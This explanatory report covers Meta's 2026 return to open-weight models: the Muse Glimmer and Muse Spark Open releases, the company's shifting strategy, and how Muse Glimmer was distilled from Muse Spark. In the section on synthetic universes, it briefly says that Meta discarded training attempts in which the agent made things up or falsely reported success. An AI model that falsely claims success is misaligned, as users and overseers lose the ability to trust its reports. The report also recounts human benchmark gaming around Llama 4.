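# Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open: Meta's return to open-weight AI models in 2026

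## What did Meta release and promise in August 2026?

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an AI model that takes in text and images and produces text. Meta built it to work as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Most models of this kind run in a company's data centres, but Muse Glimmer fits on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics card, according to the launch announcement reproduced in Davison (2026), *Meta launches open AI model*. Meta put the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the website Hugging Face for anyone to download. It had not released an open model for more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

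The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would also publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had launched that model, its most advanced, only the week before, without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg also published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words on who should control superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. The essay was part of a wider campaign that, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, included a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in July and a round of interviews.

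Muse Glimmer is a single model with about 29.6 billion parameters, according to Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The download includes the weights at full precision, a copy compressed to roughly four bits per weight for home machines, and a small add-on that speeds up the output. Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark but is a separate and far smaller model. Some of the launch coverage confused these points. Nolan described Muse Glimmer as a group of models, and Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*, called it a family. Thurrott's headline, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*, reads as if it were an open edition of Meta's best model.

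### The basic terms

A language model is a very long formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. For example, a formula that estimates the monthly rent of a flat as *a* times the floor area plus *b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Training means adjusting them until the formula fits a list of known rents, and the final values, say 15 and 200, are the weights. Anyone who has those two numbers can estimate rents, or change the numbers to suit another city, without seeing the original list. Likewise, anyone who has Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights can use or adapt the model without seeing its training data. The weights are very expensive to find, while the calculations that use them are fairly standard program code, so Sunil's description of weights as the "calculations and rules" behind an AI's behaviour is slightly off.

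Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might split "unlocking" into "un", "lock" and "ing". Muse Glimmer writes by choosing one token at a time from a vocabulary of 202,048. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. When Meta first sold access to Muse Spark in July 2026, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026). At those prices, a request with 20,000 tokens of documents and an answer of 2,000 tokens costs about 3.4 cents, and a thousand such requests cost $33.50.

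An agent can easily make that many requests, because it works in a loop. The model picks a tool, gets the result, and uses it to pick the next step. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at the weekend, then orders the ingredients. The ordering, which a chatbot would not have done, is the harder part because it takes several steps in the right sequence and any of them can fail, for example if the shop's website times out or the flour is out of stock. Davison reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer to diagnose a failed step and try again.

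A local model runs on the user's own machine instead of a company's servers. A lawyer on a train could have one summarise a contract without an internet connection, and the contract would never leave the computer. The user pays for the machine and its electricity, but not per token. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running Muse Glimmer locally for privacy and cost reasons. But Meta's engineers designed it for devices with 32 gigabytes of dedicated memory, and many laptops have far less. And when a local agent searches the web or sends an email, some information does leave the machine.

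Meta used distillation to make a capable model this small. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If a training text begins "The soup was too", the text provides only one next word, perhaps "hot". The teacher provides probabilities for the possible next words, such as 60% for "hot", 25% for "salty" and 5% for "thin", and the student learns more from these than from the single word. Muse Spark was the teacher and Muse Glimmer the student. Meta owns both, so nobody had grounds to object. The controversy Sunil mentions, in which some US lawmakers regard distillation as theft of intellectual property, is about companies that train on somebody else's model.

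"Open source" is the most contested of these terms. In software, it usually means that anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on. Weights are different from source code because nobody can look at 30 billion numbers and see how they came about. People therefore disagree about whether a model is open source if its maker withholds the training data or training code. The more modest term "open-weight" means that anyone may download the weights, whatever else the maker withholds.

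A hospital could download Muse Glimmer and train it further on its own discharge letters, but it could not rebuild the model from scratch. Meta released the weights but described the training data only as a mixture of web documents, code, mathematics, multilingual text and images. Meta still uses the term "open source". Its launch post, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, begins by announcing that the company is "open sourcing the model weights", in the sentence that Thurrott quotes, and Zuckerberg writes of "open source models" throughout the essay.

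### Who made the models, and when

Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that Meta formed in mid-2025 after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. To run it, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes the division's goal as delivering "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta uses the term "personal superintelligence" for very capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the new team as costly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff felt "whiplashed" as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from the ground up. The division also moved away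 from Llama, the family of models whose weights Meta had been giving away since February 2023.

The releases then came quickly:

- 8 April 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark, the division's first model, and keeps it closed. It powers Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners get access through a "private preview", which in the view of Fortune (2026) made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta says that it hopes to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg writes on the social network Threads that the Muse family will include "new open source models".
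- 9 July: Muse Spark 1.1 follows, with better coding and handling of long tasks. Developers can now pay to build on it, but the weights stay with Meta.
- 5 August: Meta launches Muse Spark 1.2, again with closed weights. The date follows from Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, who put the launch five days before the promise to open the model.
- 10 August: Meta releases the weights of Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg publishes his essay and promises the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.
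- 15 October: Meta releases Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them for any one token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).
- 26 October: the date on the technical report in which Meta's engineers explain how they built Muse Glimmer.

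Meta had talked about open versions since the first day of Muse Spark, so the August announcement looks less abrupt than it did to many people that week. On 10 August, Meta went from expressing a vague hope to making a commitment about a named model, which it had put on sale as a closed product five days earlier.

### Who promised what

Zuckerberg's essay does not include that commitment or name any model. He writes only that, now that Meta Superintelligence Labs is up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". That sentence alone would have committed Meta to very little, and Muse Glimmer, released the same day, arguably satisfied most of it.

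The essay does make other promises. Zuckerberg writes that Meta's independent board of directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, and a private mode for personal agents in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. The private mode would be a sizeable change. Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a report on the essay and an interview with him, notes that Meta's policies at the time let it train on nearly every interaction people had with its assistant. He also announced a fund, which Axios reports Meta seeded with $1 billion, for the communities around Meta's data centres.

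Meta's promise about Muse Spark 1.2 appears in social media posts. Zuckerberg announced Muse Glimmer on X and added, "Soon we'll also release the weights for Muse Spark 1.2". X user Paul Couvert shared the post, apparently surprised. According to Sunil, Zuckerberg made the same announcement on Instagram, in a post that Mugglehead's *Meta bets on open-weight AI with Muse Spark 1.2 and Glimmer launch* identifies as a video.

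Wang also made the promise, in slightly different terms. Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark*, a round-up of the day's AI news, relays a Reddit comment that said Wang had written on X that an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 was coming soon. This account is second-hand, but Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* also attributes the plan for an "open weight version" to him.

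News outlets reported the promise in a third wording, the only one with even a rough deadline. Axios wrote that Meta would open the weights "for a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) has "in the next few weeks".

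These differences affect what would count as keeping the promise. Zuckerberg's phrase, "the weights for Muse Spark 1.2", literally means the same weights that Meta's own service was running on in August. Wang's more careful phrase, "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2, lets Meta change the model first, for instance with more safety training, as it did before the October release. Both men spoke about the same plan on the same day, so Meta probably meant a version all along.

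The timing is even vaguer. "Soon" sets no deadline, and "in coming weeks" is only a little more specific. The wait was 66 days, or nearly nine and a half weeks. Most people in August would probably have expected a shorter wait, but it would be a stretch to say Meta missed a deadline.

The reported wording also does not specify the licence, the legal terms on which people may use the weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard, very permissive software licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on Meta's earlier terms for Llama. Zuckerberg promised the larger model at the same time and called Meta "a strong supporter of open source". Developers could easily have expected Apache 2.0 for both models, although he had promised only the weights.

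## Why did Meta stop releasing model weights, and why did it resume?

In April 2026 Meta kept its best model closed for the first time since the early Llama releases, and by then Zuckerberg had changed how he talked about openness. But Meta never announced that it was giving up open models. From 2024 to 2026 its executives kept saying that they would open some models and keep others closed.

### The 2024 letter

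In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that Meta gave up little technical advantage by opening Llama, because AI was so competitive that any one model would have close rivals anyway, according to the passages quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He also expected open models to be safer, because if everybody has roughly the same model, a government with a large data centre can run far more copies of it than a criminal with a few graphics cards, and so can keep the criminal in check.

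Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes two more of the letter's themes: openness would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies, and Meta could afford it because, unlike the makers of closed models, it did not depend on selling access to its models. But Zuckerberg left room to change course, saying on a podcast that year that opening a model might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

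### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. One of the models, Maverick, had done very well on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a different version from the one it released for download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the match-ups, changed their rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. One X user found it in 32nd place.

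Meta had also tested many unreleased models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists at least 18 of them, with code names such as "kronus" and "gaia", whose responses identified them as Llama models trained by Meta. A company that tests many versions in private can choose to publish only the luckiest score. If 18 equally good models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 18 points too high on average.

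Some critics went further and accused Meta of training on the test questions. A Meta executive replied on X that this was "simply not true" (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the same interview, reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun openly criticised the new management and had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account of Zuckerberg's reaction deserves some caution. But his claim about different models matches LMArena's statement, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta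 unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using them.

Although the episode was about test scores rather than whether weights should be public, it affected Meta's policy on weights because Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people who built the open models.

### The turn towards closed models

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and brought in Wang. By July, he and other leaders of the new lab were discussing whether to abandon Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and develop a closed one instead, according to a New York Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reports that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back after disappointing internal results. A spokesperson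 said the company's position on open source was "unchanged".

On 30 July, Meta published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he told an analyst that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had always opened some of its models and kept others closed. He also gave a reason for holding back that was unrelated to safety. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, he said, and sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors" (transcript in Meta, 2025).

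Zuckerberg's caution about safety was not much of a change, given his 2024 podcast remark, but his worry about competitors was. A year earlier, he had told people who raised that concern that they were missing the big picture. Still, Meta does not seem to have settled on closed models that day, since he talked about a future Llama 4.1 later in the same call.

The plan was firmer by December, when Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. A model codenamed Avocado, due in the spring, might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Avocado probably became Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, citing the same report, adds that support for openness inside Meta had faded after Llama 4.

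Meta staff were also frustrated that Chinese labs had used Llama to build rival products, according to a CNBC report cited in eWeek's *'Avocado' Marks Meta's Pivot From Open Source*. The Next Web (2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built some of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, and argues that a closed model would also help Meta earn back its enormous investment. Much of this rests on anonymous sources or inference, but it is consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier public statements about helping competitors, and it explains the move to closed models better than safety alone does.

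### Muse Spark, closed for the time being

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. The company's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and said Meta hoped to open future versions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and noted that the shares jumped 6%. Investors may have liked the closed weights, but they may equally have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model again.

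Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Meta first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and check that the open versions would not add new safety risks. Some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios called this a hedge that would let Meta win over developers while keeping the advantage its biggest models gave it. Other companies were moving the same way, including Alibaba, which had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models closed.

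The long gap in open releases therefore looks less like a policy, because for much of it Meta had no strong new language model to release. According to a technical post that is also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's engineers spent nine months rebuilding their methods and could then match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Behemoth existed, but it was apparently not good enough. Meta had a competitive model and kept its weights private, without committing to release them, for about four months, from 8 April to 10 August.

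### The reasons Meta gave for returning

Zuckerberg gave a practical reason and a principled one for resuming. The practical one was that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running", as he put it in Meta's essay. This fits the timing fairly well. The lab needed most of a year to produce its first model, released two updates in the summer, and then had both a large model worth releasing openly and a teacher model for a small one. But a working lab only explains why Meta was able to release weights, since the lab was already working in April, when Meta chose not to release them.

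The principled reason for releasing weights is that openness prevents a harmful concentration of power. Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. He may well believe this, and he wrote something similar in 2024. But it does not explain the timing well, because as far as anyone can tell he held the same view when Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights. At most, it explains why Meta kept open the option of releasing weights again.

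Zuckerberg did not say in the essay whether he still had the doubts he had expressed the previous summer. He had said then that models as large as Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters, were impractical for most outsiders and might be most useful to competitors.

### The reasons observers suggest

Many observers begin their explanation with Meta's weak position in the market for closed models. In August 2026, Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. There is decent evidence that Meta was behind. Kahn reported that the first Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and nearly 93% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Muse Spark did lead on a difficult health benchmark. In July, Weiss found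 that version 1.1 still trailed the rivals' flagship models on a coding leaderboard. Zuckerberg was promising "aggressive pricing" that month.

A company in that position gives up less by opening its model. Few customers will pay a premium for the fourth-best closed model, whereas the best open model from an American company attracts developers and headlines. But Meta was also behind in 2025, when the same weakness supposedly pushed it towards closed models. The explanation works only if we add that Meta had no model in 2025 that would have impressed anyone as an open release, and by August 2026 it did. It is also unlikely that Meta opened Muse Spark because paid access had failed, since developers had been able to buy access for only a month, which is very little time to judge a new business.

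Meta could afford to release the weights because of its advertising income. Constellation Research argues that Meta doesn't need revenue from its open models, so it can use them to put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do need revenue from theirs. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, which also found that Zuckerberg's essay never uses the word "advertising". Revenue from selling access to Muse Spark would have to grow enormously to be significant by comparison. At the July price of 3.35 cents for a long request, Meta would have needed nearly 18 billion such requests in a quarter, or about 195 million a day, to earn 1% of what it earned from advertising.

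Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors on the July 2025 call that she expected no meaningful revenue from generative AI in 2025 or 2026, so Meta had little income to lose by releasing weights. But this cannot explain why it changed course, because Meta relied on advertising throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026, during both open and closed releases. If anything, its finances in the summer of 2026 were a reason to keep its models closed, since a company under financial pressure would normally look for new things to sell. Quarterly capital spending had risen from $17.01 billion to $31.08 billion within a year, and free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was down to $784 million.

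Constellation Research also thinks that Meta had "read the room" about its potential users. Running a trained model, known as inference, had become expensive, and businesses wanted more control over the models they depend on. Open weights help with both, because a bank, for example, can run the model on its own machines or choose the cheapest hosting company, and nobody can withdraw or alter the model without the bank's consent. This explains why people would want Muse Glimmer better than it explains Meta's motives, since Meta earns nothing directly when a bank downloads a free model and still has to pay to run its own assistant for all its users. The analyst offers no figures or inside information to show that customers' costs influenced the decision.

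The remaining possible reason is political, since Meta can more easily ask Washington for better treatment of American open models when it has just released one. Nolan expects Meta to use its openness as an argument for government support, and Constellation Research notes that the releases put Meta in a better light at a time when some politicians were talking about banning open models. The timing fits this explanation closely. Zuckerberg's Wall Street Journal piece appeared in July. Late that month, PPC Land reported on a letter signed by 77 firms, including Meta, in a dispute over whether Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight models. About two weeks later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, promised the larger model and published a list of requests to the US government, all on the same day.

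Politics probably explains the timing and presentation of the release better than the decision itself. The Axios report shows that Meta was planning open versions by early April, months before the July letter, and that Wang already saw value in giving developers an American open option. The report is also evidence against the idea that Meta changed its mind over the summer because of rising inference costs or poor sales. Even the promise to open Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best model on the market, may not have gone beyond the April plan. Meta had said in April that it was developing larger models, and its August promises did not require it to open those.

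## How was Muse Glimmer trained from Muse Spark?

Muse Spark contributed to nearly every stage of Muse Glimmer's training. Early on, it supplied next-token probabilities for ordinary text. Later it provided worked examples of whole tasks, and towards the end it assessed Muse Glimmer's own attempts token by token. Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes this sequence but gives few quantities and even fewer comparisons.

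### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model doesn't produce probabilities directly. For every token in its vocabulary it first computes a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the unfinished sentence about the soup, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "salty" and "thin". If their logits are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, their probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

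In logit distillation, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced by IT-Online, says that the company trained Muse Glimmer "on Muse Spark's outputs". In pre-training, the first and longest stage, these outputs were Muse Spark's probabilities for the next token in web pages, code and other existing text, not text that Muse Spark had written.

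Meta saved these outputs while Muse Spark was still in pre-training. This took little extra compute, because a model in training has to compute its logits anyway. It also explains why Meta mentions "a similar data mix as the teacher" in its announcement. A likely drawback is that the earliest logits came from a teacher that had not learned much yet. Meta doesn't say whether it used those.

Meta saved only the 256 highest logits at each position in the text, about 0.13% of the more than 200,000 there, because saving them all would have been impractical. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing every logit for Llama 3, which has a smaller vocabulary, would take 128 petabytes per trillion tokens of text.

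Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For the first 95% of pre-training, Muse Glimmer's loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its usual form in distillation is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P is the teacher's distribution and Q is the student's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and large if the student gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. For example, if the teacher gives the three soup words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.09.

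For the final 5%, Meta switched to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training without a teacher. It depends only on the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next:

CE = −ln q(true next token)

If the text continues with "hot", the same student has a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If it continues with "thin", the loss is 1.61. Google had already used the basic method for *Gemma 2* (2024), training small models on a teacher's probabilities. Meta had also combined both kinds of loss for Llama 4, but it blended them throughout instead of switching from one to the other.

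### Why Meta switched for the last 5%

Keeping only the highest logits distorts what the student learns. In the soup example, which is an illustration and not Meta's implementation, the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If we keep only those two, we divide each by their sum, 0.9, so that they add up to 1 again. The student's target becomes 0.667, 0.333 and 0.

Now take a student that has already copied the teacher perfectly. Its loss ought to be zero, but against the new target it is:

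0.667 ln(0.667 / 0.6) + 0.333 ln(0.333 / 0.3) ≈ 0.105

Training therefore pushes this perfect student away from the teacher. It raises the probabilities of "hot" and "salty" and lowers that of "thin", until the student is overconfident about the common words and gives the rare one almost no probability.

Leaving the two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.3 doesn't help. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the student still drifts towards 0.667 and 0.333, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and putting any on "thin" doesn't improve its score. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses another version as its main method. This version rescales the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's, so it compares only the ratio of "hot" to "salty". That avoids the push against "thin" but leaves its probability uncontrolled, so a student that gave "hot", "salty" and "thin"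 probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would get a perfect score. Meta doesn't specify which version it used.

The distortion is much smaller with 256 tokens than with two, but it may still matter. Anshumann and colleagues trained students of 300 million parameters from a teacher of 3 billion. Using the teacher's full distribution reduced the loss on ordinary text from 2.81 to 2.75. A student given only the top 12 tokens did worse than one trained without a teacher. The top 100 gave 55% of the full benefit and the top 300 gave 77%, so Meta's 256 would have given perhaps three quarters. Both models were far smaller than Meta's, so the result may not carry over.

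Cross-entropy on real text corrects the bias because real text contains the rare tokens. If one soup in ten is too thin, the student will see "thin" in about one such sentence in ten and learn to give it a probability of 0.1. But a single word carries less information than a whole distribution, which is probably why Meta left this step until the end. Anshumann and colleagues instead saved a random sample of tokens from the teacher's distribution rather than the top ones, and about 12 tokens per position were enough to match full distillation. Meta cites their paper for the problem but did not adopt their solution.

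The same problem appears in the appendices of *Muse Glimmer 30B*, where Meta demonstrates the model's chart reading with three graphs from an unnamed training run. According to Muse Glimmer's description of the graphs, the probability the student assigns to tokens outside the top ones grows more than fivefold within a couple of dozen steps unless a term called "tail pinning" limits it. The graphs may be unrelated to Muse Glimmer's own training, but they suggest that someone at Meta was still working on how to handle the discarded tokens.

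### Averaging and mid-training

During the last 5% of pre-training, Meta saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 200 steps, for a total of 84 checkpoints. Those 16,800 steps imply that all of pre-training took about 336,000. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to suit one batch of text, and because every batch is different, the weights keep fluctuating. If one weight is 0.41, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.39 in four checkpoints, the average of 0.40 probably suits the text as a whole better than the latest value does.

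Meta tried many ways of averaging checkpoints and chose the plain average of the final checkpoint and three earlier ones, spaced 600 steps apart. The averaged model predicted text better than the final checkpoint on every dataset Meta tested, but Meta doesn't say by how much. The 600-step spacing is a slightly odd choice, since Meta reports that a spacing of 200 consistently worked better than wider ones.

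Meta then used mid-training to shift the model from general text towards agentic tasks. In the first phase, it mixed ordinary text with synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems. It used a lower learning rate than the peak in pre-training, so each step changed the weights less. The rate was a compromise, because a model that adapts quickly to synthetic data also gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

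In the second phase, Meta added records of agents using tools and extended the context, the amount of text the model can process at once, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Agents need a long context because the result of every tool call takes up space. If each call and its result take 2,000 tokens, 16 calls fill the shorter context and 64 fill the longer one. Meta used cross-entropy in this phase because it considered the teacher's logits less reliable on long and unusual material.

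### The synthetic universes

Meta generated artificial mailboxes and calendars for training a personal assistant, because real ones are private and hard to collect in large numbers. Each artificial set, which Meta calls a "universe", contains weeks of an invented person's emails, appointments, documents and messages.

The process starts with a program that draws a region, an age (usually between 25 and 35, and never under 18) and scores from 1 to 10 for five personality traits. A language model then turns these into a persona with a name, a job, hobbies and worries. For more variety, some personas start from a passage of text, and the model describes someone who might have written it. Each persona gets a network of 10 to 14 contacts.

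Next, the program fills the person's apps in a sensible order, creating contacts before emails, for example, so that the emails can come from those contacts. The simulated tools accept the same commands as the real ones and return results in the same format. If the agent sends a contact a WhatsApp message, another language model writes a reply in character.

A model then proposes goals that the available apps and contacts allow, rewrites them as natural requests and writes checks to judge the result. In an invented example, a vet in Porto asks the agent to move dinner with her brother to an evening when both are free. If nothing in her mailbox showed when he was free, the program would plan an email from him with his travel dates. The checks might be that the dinner is now on a suitable evening, that her brother has received a message about it, and that her other appointments haven't changed.

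Meta removed attempts in which the agent failed, made things up or falsely reported success, and those that broke the illusion that the user was real. Some successful attempts included a clumsy move, such as a bad tool call. Meta kept these attempts but excluded the clumsy moves from training so that Muse Glimmer wouldn't learn to copy them.

This practice may make some of Muse Glimmer's test results look better than they should. GAIA2, one of the benchmarks in Meta's comparison with rival models, also consists of simulated universes with mail, calendars and messages. Four of its five task categories closely match those Meta names for the training data, and several of its creators also worked on Muse Glimmer. Meta says it screened all its benchmarks for contamination, but screening would catch leaked test questions, not the advantage of having practised in a similar setting.

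### Copying the teacher's successes

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good behaviour. People wrote some of the examples, and others were synthetic. Meta trained the model on each dataset only about once.

Muse Spark provided many of the examples. It had already been through several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks and received rewards for doing well. Meta kept the attempts with rewards above a threshold and gave priority to later ones, when Muse Spark had become more capable. Each record contained the entire attempt, including the reasoning and tool calls, but Meta deleted the rewards and graders' comments. It also dropped any attempt that revealed Muse Spark's identity, since Muse Glimmer might otherwise have introduced itself as Muse Spark.

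A company distilling another developer's model could do much less. Outside companies can't get the logits of many closed models, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), so they have to train on the text the model produces. They also wouldn't have the developer's record of which attempts earned high rewards. Muse Glimmer is therefore a poor guide to what the companies in the political dispute over distillation can achieve.

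### Correcting the student's own mistakes

Imitating good examples doesn't teach a student model how to recover from its own mistakes. If Muse Spark always looks for an invoice in the right folder, its examples never show what to do after looking in the wrong one. Muse Glimmer will sometimes look in the wrong folder, and it may well make another mistake then because it hasn't seen that situation in training.

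Such errors add up quickly over long tasks. Suppose a student makes a mistake once in a thousand steps. If it always recovers at the next step, a task of 100 steps contains 0.1 wrong steps on average. If it never recovers, the average is about 5, and in a task of 200 steps it is about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the general worst case, in which the error grows with the square of the length.

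On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student act first. Muse Glimmer attempts a task, and at every token Muse Spark computes its own probabilities for what should come next, given everything that Muse Glimmer has written so far. After the search in the wrong folder, the teacher might give a high probability to trying another folder and a low one to telling the user that the invoice doesn't exist. The student then moves towards those probabilities, and so learns how to recover. In the original version, by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the loss for one attempt y of N tokens is:

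Loss(y) = (1/N) Σₙ KL( P(· | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) )

Training reduces the average of this divergence over many attempts. The divergence is the same as before, except that it is measured on text the student wrote. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on students with 77 to 800 million parameters. The improvement over the starting model was 2.1 times as large as with earlier kinds of distillation for summaries, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. These were small models doing short tasks, so the study is better evidence for the principle than for how much an agent like Muse Glimmer would benefit. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how the method has since spread to many areas of training, including interactive agents.

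Developers can also swap P and Q in the divergence, which changes what a small student learns when it can't fully copy the teacher. In the original form, the student has to give some probability to everything the teacher might do, and may spread its probability too thinly. In the swapped form, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, the student is penalized heavily for doing things the teacher would rarely do, but only lightly for ignoring some of the teacher's good options. This tends to make its answers more reliable and less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Meta doesn't reveal which form it used.

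On-policy distillation also has a weakness, because a student gets no feedback on clever approaches it never tries. *CoRD* (2026) found that the student started out 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher in situations only the teacher reached than in situations the student reached itself, and that on-policy distillation left most of that gap in place. This is a good reason to begin with the teacher's own examples, as Meta did.

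### Reinforcement learning and reasoning strengths

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Muse Glimmer's scores came from automatic checks of its answers, tests of whether an agent had completed its task, and models that predict human preferences. Other scores covered privacy and safety.

Reinforcement learning can in principle let a student overtake its teacher, since the student no longer has to agree with the teacher to do well. But a single score after 100 steps barely shows which steps were good, whereas on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. Meta found that doing on-policy distillation first consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning, and that this was better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size. Both findings are plausible, but *Muse Glimmer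 30B* includes no numbers for them. The stages may also have overlapped, since InfoQ's August article *Meta Open-Sources Muse Glimmer* describes post-training as a blend of all three methods.

Meta also used reinforcement learning to teach Muse Glimmer to reason for longer or shorter periods before answering, depending on which reasoning strength the user chooses: low, medium, high or xhigh. In training, the model attempted the same problem many times. Meta divided the attempts into groups with different strengths and deducted points for length according to the group.

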